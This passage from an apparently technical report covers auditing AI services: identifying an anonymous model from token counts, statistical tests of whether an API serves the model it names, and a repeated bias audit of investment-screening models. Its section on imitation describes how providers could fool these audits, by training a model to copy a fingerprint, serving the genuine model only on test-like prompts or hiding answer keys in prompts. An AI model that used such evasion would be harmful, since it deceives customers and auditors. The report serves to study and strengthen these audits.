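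The raw counts can differ even between models with the same tokenizer, because an operator may add hidden instructions to every request. If T(x) is the number of tokens in a text x, u is the user's text and s is the hidden text, the service reports

reported count = T(s) + T(u)

For two services with the same tokenizer, T(u) cancels out when the auditor subtracts one count from the other:

difference = T(s₁) − T(s₂)

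The difference should therefore be the same for every text. Ox Alpha's counts were 102 tokens for a short question about its identity, 198 for a long Chinese text and 197 for a long English one. Each was exactly 75 higher than GLM-5.3's count for the same text.

The derivation assumes that the hidden text is fixed, that it does not merge with the start of the user's text, and that the service reports its counts honestly. Under those assumptions, a shared tokenizer guarantees a constant difference. If the difference varies, either the tokenizers are different or one of the assumptions is false. But a constant difference does not prove that the tokenizers are the same, because two different tokenizers can produce counts that differ by a fixed amount on the auditor's chosen texts. This happens easily with short texts, which have few places where the tokenizers could split them differently.

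Xi found three such coincidences among models from other developers. The table gives the number of tokens by which Ox Alpha's count exceeded each model's:

| Model | Short texts only | All 20 texts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| step-3.7-flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| kimi-k3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

A rule that used only the short texts accepted both GLM models and all three wrong ones. On those texts, step-3.7-flash had the same difference as the GLM models. A rule that used texts of every length accepted only the GLM models.

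The comparison slightly exaggerates the benefit of longer texts, because the short-text rule allowed the difference to vary by two tokens while the full rule allowed no variation. If the short-text rule had been equally strict, it would have rejected kimi-k3 and probably accepted two wrong models instead of three. The full rule also rejected three more models from other families, for a total of six correct rejections and no false acceptances. With only six tests, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 39%, by the formula for a run without failures.

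*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested the same kind of evidence on 24 pairs of models, labelled as same-family or different-family according to their published names. Each pair's score was the share of 30 texts that gave the most common difference in token counts, so a constant difference scored 1. Chen used 12 pairs to choose a threshold of 0.725, which perfectly separated same-family from different-family pairs, and fixed it before testing the other 12. Six of those 12 could not be scored, mostly because services limited the number of requests or left out the token counts. Of the remaining six, the test correctly rejected both different-family pairs but recognised only two of the four same-family pairs.

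These misses mean that an auditor cannot rule out a family just because the token counts disagree. Two versions of DeepSeek V4 scored only 0.43, perhaps because the developer had changed the tokenizer or the hidden text. Xi's requirement of an exactly constant difference is stricter still. Three of the six same-family pairs that Chen used to set the threshold would have failed it unless the auditor first discarded some unstable texts. The results are more reassuring about false acceptances, since none of the eight usable pairs from different families reached the threshold. GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2 scored a perfect 1, which agrees with the Ox Alpha audit.

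Even a proven match between tokenizers could not, on its own, have distinguished a Z.ai model from another company's modified copy of one. A company that adapts another developer's openly available model normally keeps its tokenizer.

### Behavioural probes

In Stage 3, the auditor sends questions, images, video and audio to the model and examines its answers and error messages. Ox Alpha handled images and video, and its reasoning controls worked like those of GLM models. However, its answers about recent events suggested an earlier knowledge cut-off, and users investigating separately had taken similar evidence to mean that the model was based on the older GLM-5. After the reveal, Xi ranked knowledge questions below configuration and token counts. The ranking is plausible but rests largely on the one case that prompted it.

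Answers also vary from run to run. Xi asked GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash eight questions from an existing identification tool, three times each, and the answers changed between runs for 14 of the 16 model-question pairs. Neither the style nor the content of the answers distinguished the two models.

Behaviour can still expose forged token counts. In a controlled experiment, Xi passed off a Kimi model as GLM-5.3 and rewrote its token counts to match. The forgery passed the token-count test, but the model identified itself as Kimi when asked. An operator who also stopped the model from naming itself, as Z.ai had done with Ox Alpha, might have escaped detection.

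### Four levels of identity

Xi states an identification at up to four levels, each more specific than the one before:

| Level | Conclusion from the data of 23 August | What Z.ai announced |
|---|---|---|
| Family (developer and generation) | Z.ai's GLM | GLM, fifth generation |
| Version line | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Variant (such as Flash, Turbo or Max) | None asserted | Flash |
| Exact checkpoint (one particular set of weights) | None asserted | Weights released to the public |

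The token counts supported the claim about the model's family. They matched GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 equally well, so the claim about the version line rested on the configuration. Nothing in the audit singled out the Flash variant, and Xi counts it as consistent with the evidence after the fact rather than as a successful prediction. An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs usually cannot identify the exact checkpoint. For example, *Model Overview* describes running the model with W8A8 quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory. This can change a model's answers but leaves the token counts unchanged.

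The version line was correct as a product name but gives less information about the model than it seems to. According to Microsoft, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* lists a total of 744 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) for GLM-5.2, but only 320 billion for GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a substantially different design. A user who took "GLM-5.3" to mean that Ox Alpha would perform like GLM-5.3 would have relied on tests of a different model. If Z.ai had given the new model another version number, the same evidence would have produced a wrong answer at this level.

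An auditor may also stop before the first level and report "cannot attribute". Xi did this for Aurora, an anonymous model the platform had since removed, because the main surviving clue was a context window of 128,000 tokens, which was common at the time. For two other removed models, Cypher and Owl, the archived settings supported only tentative guesses, though the guess about Owl later proved right.

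Letting an auditor decline to name a model removes the pressure to name the nearest candidate, but makes a method harder to score, because an auditor who always declined would never make a false identification. Fingerprint studies have the same problem with "inconclusive" answers. The remedy is to report how often the auditor declined as well as how often the identifications were wrong. Chen reports that half of the second set of pairs could not be scored, and keeps them separate from the pairs that did not match.

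### How far one correct answer supports the method

Ox Alpha is the only case in which Xi ran the whole procedure on an unidentified model and later learned the answer. Z.ai's GLM family was an obvious suspect. Before the reveal, SiliconANGLE reported that Z.ai had tested GLM-5 anonymously and had released GLM-5.3 six days before Ox Alpha appeared. Others suspected Xiaomi, and NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved* mentions speculation about Microsoft. If half of informed guesses would have named Z.ai, even a method that always finds the right family would be only twice as likely as an informed guess to give the correct answer, so the result favors the method over guessing by a likelihood ratio of at most 2.

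Xi also examined ten earlier anonymous releases whose developers were already known. The settings listed at launch matched the official specification in seven, the context windows differed by 0.1% in two, and they differed substantially in one (Polaris Alpha). None pointed to the wrong developer. But this only checked whether operators list their settings truthfully. It didn't require anyone to identify a model, and in most cases the listing page had at least partly disclosed which model it was.

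The ten cases help to estimate only one part of the likelihood ratio, which is how often the settings match when the auditor has the right model. They do not show how often the settings would match a wrong model. For a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, this may happen often, since 48 of the 422 catalogue entries had it. The ten were also the only ones, out of 20 anonymous releases that Xi found, with both an archived specification and a known identity. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) reports that a method based on one-word answers assigned 165 models to the right family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. No comparable figure exists for the four-stage audit.

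### Committing to an answer before the reveal

Xi did not deposit a written prediction about Ox Alpha on 23 August. The evidence that there was one is a set of dated files from that day, kept by the author, containing the catalogue and the token counts. Even if every date is right, the files record measurements, not the conclusion drawn from them, so readers cannot check how confident the author was in GLM-5.3 or whether the decision not to name a variant came before the reveal.

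Xi acknowledges that this is weaker than publishing a commitment in advance, which the paper now recommends. The auditor writes the conclusion and its confidence level in a file and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The auditor then posts the hash somewhere public that records the time, and releases the file after the reveal. Anyone can then recompute the hash to confirm that the conclusion has not changed. The auditor can keep the prediction secret until the reveal, so the operator does not learn which evidence to hide.

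A hash cannot show that the auditor made only one prediction. Someone could post hashes of five predictions, each naming a different developer, and later reveal only the correct one, or publish only the audits that succeeded. Auditors can prevent this by announcing each case when they begin it and revealing every hashed prediction at the end.

Xi did record a prediction for another anonymous model, Big Pickle, in a file dated 24 August. Xi predicted GLM-5 or GLM-5.1 with low to medium confidence and noted that the service did not provide the token counts needed for Stage 2. Big Pickle was still anonymous when the audit ended, after more than eight months on the market, so the prediction could not be checked.

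## Testing whether an API serves the model it names

Customers cannot easily check that a provider is serving the model it names. They usually reach a large language model through an API (application programming interface), which receives text over the internet and returns the model's answer. A provider can save money by using a smaller or older model than the one it advertises. It can also alter the advertised model, for example by quantizing it (storing its numbers at lower precision). Customers see only the returned text, so an auditor has to compare that text with answers known to come from the advertised model.

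### The equality test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends a set of prompts to an endpoint (the address at which a provider serves one model) and to a reference copy, such as the developer's published weights. The auditor then tries to refute the null hypothesis that both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution.

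The false-alarm rate is how often the auditor flags an endpoint when the null hypothesis is true. The auditor chooses this rate in advance, usually 5% or 1%. The test's power is how often the auditor flags an endpoint that does differ, and it depends on the size of the difference and the number of answers.

To compare two answers to the same prompt, the auditor counts the positions at which they have the same character or token. The test then combines three averages:

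distance = agreement within the reference answers + agreement within the API's answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets agree about as much as answers within a set, so the distance is close to zero. To find out how large the distance can get by chance, the auditor draws many pairs of samples from the reference copy alone and measures the distance between the samples in each pair. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the auditor flags the endpoint if its distance is larger than 95% of these reference distances.

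In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test's median power against quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. When the test has that much power against an alteration, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.774/0.05, or about 15, in favour of the alteration. A pass has a ratio of 0.226/0.95, so it reduces the odds of the alteration only by a factor of about four. The test had much less power against the mildest alteration, a change from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

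In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that nine companies used to serve Meta's Llama models, and flagged 11. They accepted an endpoint if its answers fitted either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of the model, since both are common. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would expect less than one flag on average if all 31 endpoints served the models they named, so chance does not explain the result.

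But the test doesn't show why an endpoint differs. On one set of prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as Llama-3 8B was from GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model. Yet Perplexity's answers looked like less varied versions of Llama's own, so a different sampling setting could explain the difference.

### When only some requests go to another model

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by diverting only some requests. If P is the distribution of the advertised model's answers, R is the substitute's and ε is the diverted share, the endpoint's answers follow

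Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

At ε = 10%, nine answers in ten are genuine.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to test whether an API serves the model it names, using only one API answer per prompt. For each prompt, the auditor generates 100 answers with a local copy of the named model. The local model also lists possible next tokens from most to least likely at each point in an answer, and the auditor scores every answer by how far down these lists its tokens tend to fall. The auditor then finds where the API answer's score ranks among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so too many high, low or middling ranks across the prompts are evidence that the models differ.

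The prompts come from real conversations and never repeat, so a provider would find it hard to recognise the audit and send those requests to the genuine model. The test has more power than the earlier one in most of the published comparisons, but both tests fail to reliably detect some alterations. Averaged over all shares of requests diverted to the altered model, from 0 to 100%, the newer test's power was between 39% and 64% against 4-bit versions of three models. Against 8-bit versions of two of them it was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. The auditor also needs the model's weights, so this method can't be used to audit closed models such as GPT or Claude.

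IRIS, a method that Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe, does without the weights. The auditor asks for random digits or coin flips, which language models produce with characteristic biases. Using labelled answers from the reference endpoint and likely substitutes, the auditor trains a classifier and defines a "tell" as an answer that would be unusual for the advertised model. Suppose the substitute gives a tell with probability q and the advertised model almost never does. By the same reasoning as for a run without failures, to keep the chance of seeing no tell below δ the auditor needs about

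m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

requests. With 10% of requests diverted, a substitute that gives a tell half the time, and δ = 5%, that comes to 60 requests. Halving the diverted share doubles the number. If the advertised model gives tells nearly as often as the substitute, however, the number grows with 1/ε², and halving the share quadruples it. The auditor can estimate these rates from a cheap trial and fix the number of requests before contacting the suspect endpoint, which prevents the auditor from continuing until something looks wrong.

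Zhang and colleagues simulated dishonest services by mixing real answers from 17 commercial models. When 30% of requests went to a substitute model and each audit used 80 requests, the mean power was 85% and the false-alarm rate was 1.7%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 50. These figures cover only 218 of the 272 pairs of models, because the models in the other 54 pairs did not differ enough. Many of those 54 pairs were closely related models, which are plausible substitutes for each other. If the method caught none of these 54 substitutions, its mean power over all 272 pairs would be 68%.

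### What an honest provider may change

A provider can serve the advertised weights and still produce a different distribution of answers. Providers choose a temperature (a setting that makes answers more or less varied), may penalise repetition, and may add a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message). They rarely document these choices. If the null hypothesis allows only one configuration, an auditor will flag honest providers for choosing another.

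Even a missing space can make a test flag an endpoint. When Zhu and colleagues tested a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the equality test flagged it every time, while their own test usually passed it. The service was omitting the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After they restored the space, the equality test flagged the endpoint 21% of the time. Serving software also introduces variation, because the calculations can depend on how many requests a server processes together. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same model, and attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software.

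These effects can make a flag weak evidence. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites a study, AgentProv, in which added system prompts led the equality test to reject honest models 67% of the time and the rank-based test 53% of the time. Even if both tests caught every dishonest provider, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5 for the equality test and 1.9 for the rank-based test.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address the problem with a composite null hypothesis, one that covers a whole set of legitimate configurations. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and measures how surprising it finds each answer from the API. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The score for an answer is

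z = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of the surprisal)

A higher temperature makes all the answers more surprising, while a substitute that handles a few requests affects only those answers. The auditor therefore finds the temperature at which the batch's scores add up to about zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold for this count, the auditor repeats the procedure on local answers under 16 to 19 configurations with different temperatures, penalties, system prompts and precisions. The auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed at most 5% of the time under each configuration, and uses the largest as the threshold.

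Mei and colleagues checked the threshold on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest from the providers' documentation and a short test. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. When they left the repetition penalties out of the set and used short answers, the rate rose to 26.9% for one endpoint, run by the model's own developer, who applies such a penalty.

The power varied enormously with the substitute. For ordinary requests with long answers, and 200 requests per audit, it was:

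| Advertised model | Substitute | 5% diverted | 10% diverted | 25% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

A pass is therefore good evidence that the provider is not sending a tenth of its Qwen3.8 traffic to DeepSeek, but no evidence about whether it is sending that tenth to the previous Qwen release as served by its developer. The median power at 10% was 99% over all 16 combinations tested, so readers of a report that gave only the median would miss this difference.

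Allowing for legitimate variation reduces a test's power. With thresholds set to cover the same configurations, neither the equality test nor the rank-based test detected any cases of 10% substitution in the main comparison. However, Mei and colleagues work for the company that developed API-TAIL and used their own adaptations of the rival tests, so this comparison needs independent repetition.

The auditor also has to decide which configurations count as legitimate. Mei and colleagues set aside endpoints that used 4-bit weights or had a documented system prompt of their own. They flagged one endpoint with such a prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. Whether that endpoint's customers got the advertised model depends on what the provider promised. A report therefore has to state which configurations it accepts so that readers can interpret a flag.

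### Forty one-word answers

An equality test checks whether an endpoint differs from one model, while Parikh's method finds which of 94 known models the endpoint most resembles. The auditor asks for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a sound" or "Name a poet". Most models give the same few answers, but each also has some unusual answers that it tends to repeat. For example, a model may name petrichor as a smell when most others name lavender.

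Parikh asked each model up to 96 questions, eight times each, and counted the answers. To identify a new set of answers, the auditor gives each candidate model the score

Σ log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

where, for each question, n is the number of times the candidate gave that answer before, N is the number of its earlier answers to the question, and V is the number of different answers from all the models, plus one. The 0.1 keeps a single new answer from ruling out a candidate completely. The highest score wins. The difference between two candidates' scores is the logarithm of an estimated likelihood ratio, on the assumption that the answers are independent. A hidden system prompt could break that assumption by shifting many answers at once.

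With one answer to each of 40 questions, Parikh identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing, and the model's family 96.0% of the time. In a similar 40-question test, Parikh's score did much better than counting matches with each model's most common answers, which was right 76% of the time. Much of the information comes from rare answers.

The figure of 92.5% does not by itself say how strongly an identification favours one model over another. Suppose the method names model X. The following ratios are an illustration and are not Parikh's. If every model's errors were spread evenly over the other 93, the method would mistake any particular one of them for X with a probability of 0.075/93, or about 0.08%. The likelihood ratio for X against an average alternative would be

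0.925 / (0.075/93) ≈ 1,150

But suppose X has a sibling, and all of the sibling's errors consist of being mistaken for X. Against that sibling, the ratio would be only

0.925 / 0.075 ≈ 12

On the ENFSI scale, the support falls from "strong" to "moderate", even though the method and its accuracy haven't changed. The actual ratio lies between the two values. Parikh's two accuracy figures imply that 3.5 percentage points of the 7.5% error rate came from confusing models in the same family. If all of those errors involved one sibling model, the ratio against it would be about 26. An auditor who suspects a particular substitute therefore needs the error rate for that pair of models, not the average.

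In a separate audit, Parikh tested providers on OpenRouter, the service that hosted Ox Alpha. This audit used all 96 questions, four times each, so the accuracy for 40 answers does not apply to it. Of 96 endpoints that could be scored, 92 most resembled the model they claimed to serve. The other four were:

| Claimed model | Most similar model | Rank of the claimed model among 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
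|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | Another model served under the name |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably the right model with reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The first case is convincing because three kinds of evidence agree. The endpoint's answers were nothing like Llama's, two of three replies identified the model as Gemma 4, and the token counts billed for three messages matched Gemma's exactly. The billed counts exceeded Llama's by 5, 3 and 3 tokens, whereas a shared tokenizer would be expected to give a constant difference. The provider told Parikh that the endpoint served Meta's official version of Llama 4 Maverick, but did not address the token counts.

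The Kimi case could easily have become a false accusation, because when Parikh turned reasoning off at the other providers of Kimi K2.5, all three that gave usable answers also resembled Kimi K2. The DeepSeek endpoint resembled Qwen in the first run and Grok in two later ones, so neither result is strong evidence of which model it served. Mistral ran the Mistral endpoint itself, and might have been serving a newer release under the older name or adding a prompt that changed the answers.

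Audits should also describe the 92 matches carefully. The method always names one of its 94 models, so it would assign an unknown model to the nearest known relative. Eighteen of the 92 matched endpoints still differed detectably from other endpoints serving the same model. A provider that diverted a tenth of its requests to another model would probably also have matched, since the rest of its answers would have been genuine.

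### Which claim the evidence supports

Ox Alpha's audit stated identity at several levels, and claims about live services need the same care. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims about a model's family, its version, a deployed endpoint and the routing of a single request, and points out that evidence for one does not prove the others.

LIDAR identifies the model inside a coding agent, a system that reads files, edits code and runs tests. The harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, affects what the agent does, so the auditor collects separate reference data for each harness. The auditor gives the agent three pairs of tasks, which show whether it checks its edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when the specification contradicts the tests. The six runs make one fingerprint. Among 24 models from eight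 families, LIDAR identified the right one 91.4% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the harness.

Those figures are for cases where the true model is one of the 24. When Wang and colleagues added unfamiliar models from the same families and allowed the answer "unknown", the balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the types of case) was about 80%. If the method were right 80% of the time for both familiar and unfamiliar models, a result of "familiar" would have a likelihood ratio of only 4. Auditors seldom know that the true model is on the list, so the 80% figure is usually more relevant.

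FLIPS (Richardeau et al., 2026) identifies a model's configuration from biases in the random binary sequences the model produces. It treats the same model with a different system prompt or precision as a different instance. According to Parikh, it identified 96% of cases among 237 such instances, and 90% when the instance might not be on the list. A mismatch in FLIPS may therefore mean only that the provider has changed the system prompt, whereas Parikh's method can often still identify the right version after such a change.

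| Method | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equality and rank-based tests | The endpoint differs from the reference configuration | Whether the cause is another model or another setting |
| API-TAIL | More answers are atypical than the accepted configurations explain | Which model gave them |
| IRIS | Some share of requests went to another model, which it can name if it has reference data | Which requests |
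| Forty Questions | One version is the closest of 94 | The configuration, and whether the provider diverts some requests |
| LIDAR | One version is the closest among the registered models, in a given harness | Which model handled each step |
| FLIPS | One configuration is the closest among those on file | Whether a mismatch involves different weights |

None of these methods proves which model answered a particular customer's request. API-TAIL comes closest because it scores individual answers, but its thresholds allowed five to eight atypical answers in an honest batch of 200. One strange answer is therefore weak evidence that the provider switched models.

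### Imitation and its limits

A provider who knows the test can try to pass it with the wrong model. Wang and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a study showing that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate the fingerprint of a better one. This pushes the likelihood ratio of a match towards 1, because the imitation becomes about as likely to match as the real model. Parikh's questions are public, so a provider could also send them to the genuine model or put an answer key in a hidden prompt. Parikh suggests keeping some questions secret, but did not test this defence or any of these attacks. Zhu and colleagues also did not test their method against a provider who knew how it worked and sent another model only the prompts that would escape detection.

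No test of outputs can separate two models that give every answer with the same probability. If they differ slightly, so that no set of answers to a prompt differs in probability by more than d, then after n independent requests

power − false-alarm rate ≤ n × d

With d = 0.0005 and 200 requests, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% can have a power of at most 15%. More requests raise this limit, but they don't help if the provider serves the genuine model on every prompt that resembles a test. All the answers in the audit would then come from the genuine model, and the auditor would not know which model answers other prompts.

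A model can learn to imitate another model's answers, so one option is to rely on cryptography instead of behaviour. A digital signature is hard to forge because making one requires a secret key. Wang and colleagues mention TrustedARI, a system that uses cryptographic records to support claims about the path a request took. A signature shows who vouched for a record, but connecting the record to the actual computation also requires something like trusted hardware or a mathematical proof. Gao and colleagues describe proofs that a provider could attach to each answer. These need the provider's cooperation, and in one 2022 system, proving a single prediction took 41 minutes for a model with only 68 million parameters, far smaller than current language models.

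### The audit of unofficial APIs

Substitution seems to be much more common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models unofficially. Zhang and colleagues report that about 45.8% of the endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and that one sold as GPT-5 had the fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Parikh's rate of 4 in 96 came from a different market, in which providers serve models with public weights through a single platform.

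The failure rate can differ from the rate of fraud because some honest endpoints fail and some dishonest ones pass. Suppose the check catches 95% of substitutions. If it also fails 5% of honest endpoints, a failure rate of 45.8% implies that about 45% of the endpoints were substitutes. If hidden prompts and other settings raise that false-alarm rate to 30%, the implied share falls to about 24%. These error rates are invented, but the difference between the two results shows why an audit of a whole market should publish its false-alarm rate on honest endpoints next to the number of failures.

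*Real Money, Fake Models* also applied the equality test to eight model configurations from three of the resellers, because a single fingerprint could miss something. The results broadly agreed with the fingerprinting. At one reseller, for example, both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official versions on a mathematics test and a science test. The paper adds that the equality test should not be treated as certifying that a provider serves the right model, since it compares answers only on the sampled prompts.

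### Why finding no difference does not show a match

In the 2024 audit, Together AI passed every equality test, although the company had disclosed that it used quantization. (Liang is a co-founder of the company, as disclosed in the paper.) These results do not show that quantization left the models unchanged. Any difference can go undetected if an auditor collects too few answers, so passing a test designed to find differences cannot establish that none are large enough to matter.

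Showing that two models do not differ materially requires an equivalence test. The auditor first sets an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that would still count as immaterial. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least m in either direction, and the auditor tries to reject it. In the usual version, the models count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies entirely between −m and +m. A small sample widens the interval, so it makes the models more likely to fail this test, whereas it would make them more likely to pass a test whose null hypothesis is no difference.

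Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, applied this standard to compressed models, which developers often describe as practically as accurate as the originals. The number of test questions depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right, a proportion that can be written D:

n = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √D / m]²

On each question the difference between the models is +1, −1 or 0, so if they are equally accurate overall, its variance is D. The number 1.645 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and Singh chose 0.842 for a power of 80%. With typical values of D from published results (0.140 for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, and 0.120 for all the tests together), the numbers are:

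| Equivalence margin | Questions needed on MMLU | Questions needed, all tests pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 8,656 | 7,420 |
| 2 percentage points | 2,164 | 1,855 |
| 3 percentage points | 962 | 825 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. The figures also assume that the models are equally accurate. If one is actually a point worse, an auditor using a two-point margin needs roughly four times as many questions, because the true difference is only one point from the margin.

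The sample sizes look too small even for equal models. Two models pass only if their measured difference is within m − 1.645 standard errors of zero, which at these sample sizes is 0.842 standard errors. If the models are equal, a normally distributed estimate falls that close to zero about 60% of the time, not 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 39% more questions, or about 3,000 on MMLU for a margin of two points.

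D matters because gains and losses cancel out in the overall score. Singh compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by only 0.58 points. But one version alone solved 9.1% of the problems, and the other alone solved 8.5%. Of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original in public records, 145 showed identical scores, and in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In about 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data were not enough either to detect a difference or to show equivalence within two points.

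Singh then audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None set a margin in advance or released the answers to individual questions for the tests it relied on. Ten used words such as "negligible" with no number, and the other six gave a measured result. Five reported too little to check whether the test was large enough. Of the other 11, only one used fewer questions than the approximate number needed for a margin of two points. Most of the claims that could be checked may well be defensible, but readers had no stated standard to check them against.

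The audit shows why the margin has to be set before the results are known. In an earlier version, Singh used each source's own largest reported difference as its margin and counted four claims as falling short. Singh withdrew that analysis because a measured result is not a standard anyone had set, and returned to the two-point margin fixed before the audit.

Singh recommends that a report state the margin and result of the equivalence test, the proportion of questions on which the models differ, and the number of questions needed and used. Singh also recommends releasing the individual answers. Passing this test supports a claim about accuracy on one benchmark, but not a claim that the API serves the named model, because two different models can have the same score.

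An auditor of an API can set a margin for the share of requests diverted to another model. Suppose half of a particular substitute's responses would contain a telltale sign that the advertised model never produces. If 80 responses contain no such sign, the 95% upper bound on the share of requests going to that substitute is about 3/(80 × 0.5), or 7.5%. That is within a margin of 10% but not one of 5%.

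## A bias audit repeated over thirteen months

Testing an API can show, at best, which model answered on the day of the test. A bias audit also describes a model on one day, but companies and regulators may rely on the result for months. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) checked how well such a result lasts by running the same audit in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026, with 248,400 API calls in all.

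The paper is a single-author preprint about one task, screening start-ups for investment. Facchini wrote the theory and three of the four hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data, so those rounds can fit the theory but do not test it independently. Facchini also discloses using Claude, including one of the audited versions, to draft much of the text and help write the analysis scripts.

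### The experiment

In each call, a model was asked to act as an experienced venture capitalist, read a short pitch, and decide whether to invest and how many euros. The main pitch was for an AI language-learning tool. Only the founder's name, pronouns and university changed. The 36 names signalled gender and one of six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma). The founder had attended an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing each name with each university gives 216 founder profiles. A model-run consists of 25 calls for each profile, or 5,400 calls to one model about one pitch.

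Facchini counted a rejection as zero euros and measured the advantage of an elite university, the "elite premium", as Cohen's d:

d = (mean amount for elite founders − mean amount for other founders) / standard deviation of the amounts

In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 offered elite founders €16,950 more on average, an effect size (d) of 0.47. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. Facchini does not claim that this premium is unfair, since investors may have good reasons to value a degree.

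Facchini tested changes at two levels. A call-level test treats every call as independent, and its result applies to these 36 names. A name-level test checks whether the result would hold for other names, and is stricter because repeated calls with the same name provide little evidence about other names. Facchini also corrected for the number of comparisons, because without a correction, nine independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time.

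### The same name a year later

Of the four models in the first round, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. The prompts were identical in every character. These are five of the nine effects that Facchini compared, measured in d:

| Effect | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
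| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

A joint test of all nine effects showed a change in the overall pattern between the two Septembers (p = 0.005). The evidence that any single effect changed is weaker. Four changes, including the fall in the elite premium, were significant at call level, but none was significant at name level after correction. The joint test's p-value may be too low, because the test uses a standard approximation that can be unreliable with only 36 names.

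Whether the 2025 result could still be used depends on how precise an answer the user needs. Five of the nine effects, including the elite premium, counted as unchanged with an equivalence margin of 0.20, but none did with a margin of 0.10. Facchini had not fixed either margin in advance. Someone who needed to know the premium only to within 0.20 could have kept using the 2025 figure, but the test did not show that the effect of a French name had stayed within that margin.

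In an exploratory breakdown, the fall in the overall premium for elite universities came almost entirely from one pair, Harvard and Utah. Harvard's premium over Utah fell from €29,269 to €17,629, while Oxford's over Sussex stayed near €17,000 and Tsinghua's over Harbin stayed below €5,000.

Facchini distinguishes two ways in which a provider can change what a model name returns. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes its serving setup, such as the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. The outputs cannot show which of these happened to GPT-4.1. The client did not log the name of the model that answered in 2025, so even that model's identity is inferred from the code that made the calls.

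### Successor models

Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411, while Together AI, the company hosting DeepSeek-V3.1, withdrew it from the service that Facchini had used. A company relying on any of these audits would have had to switch models or find another host. The table compares the four original models with their successors:

| Original and successor | Elite premium (d) | Elite premium (euros) |
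|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 → 0.34 | 12,966 → 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.7 Flash | 0.42 → 0.41 | 32,141 → 21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and V4 Pro | 0.24 → 0.77 | 31,421 → 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 and 2512 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 24,084 → 19,691 |

The premium remained in every pair, but the two measures of it often changed differently. Mistral's d more than doubled although the gap in euros shrank, because the new model's offers varied much less (the standard deviation fell from €106,000 to €39,000). A report that gave only one measure would mislead readers about how the other changed.

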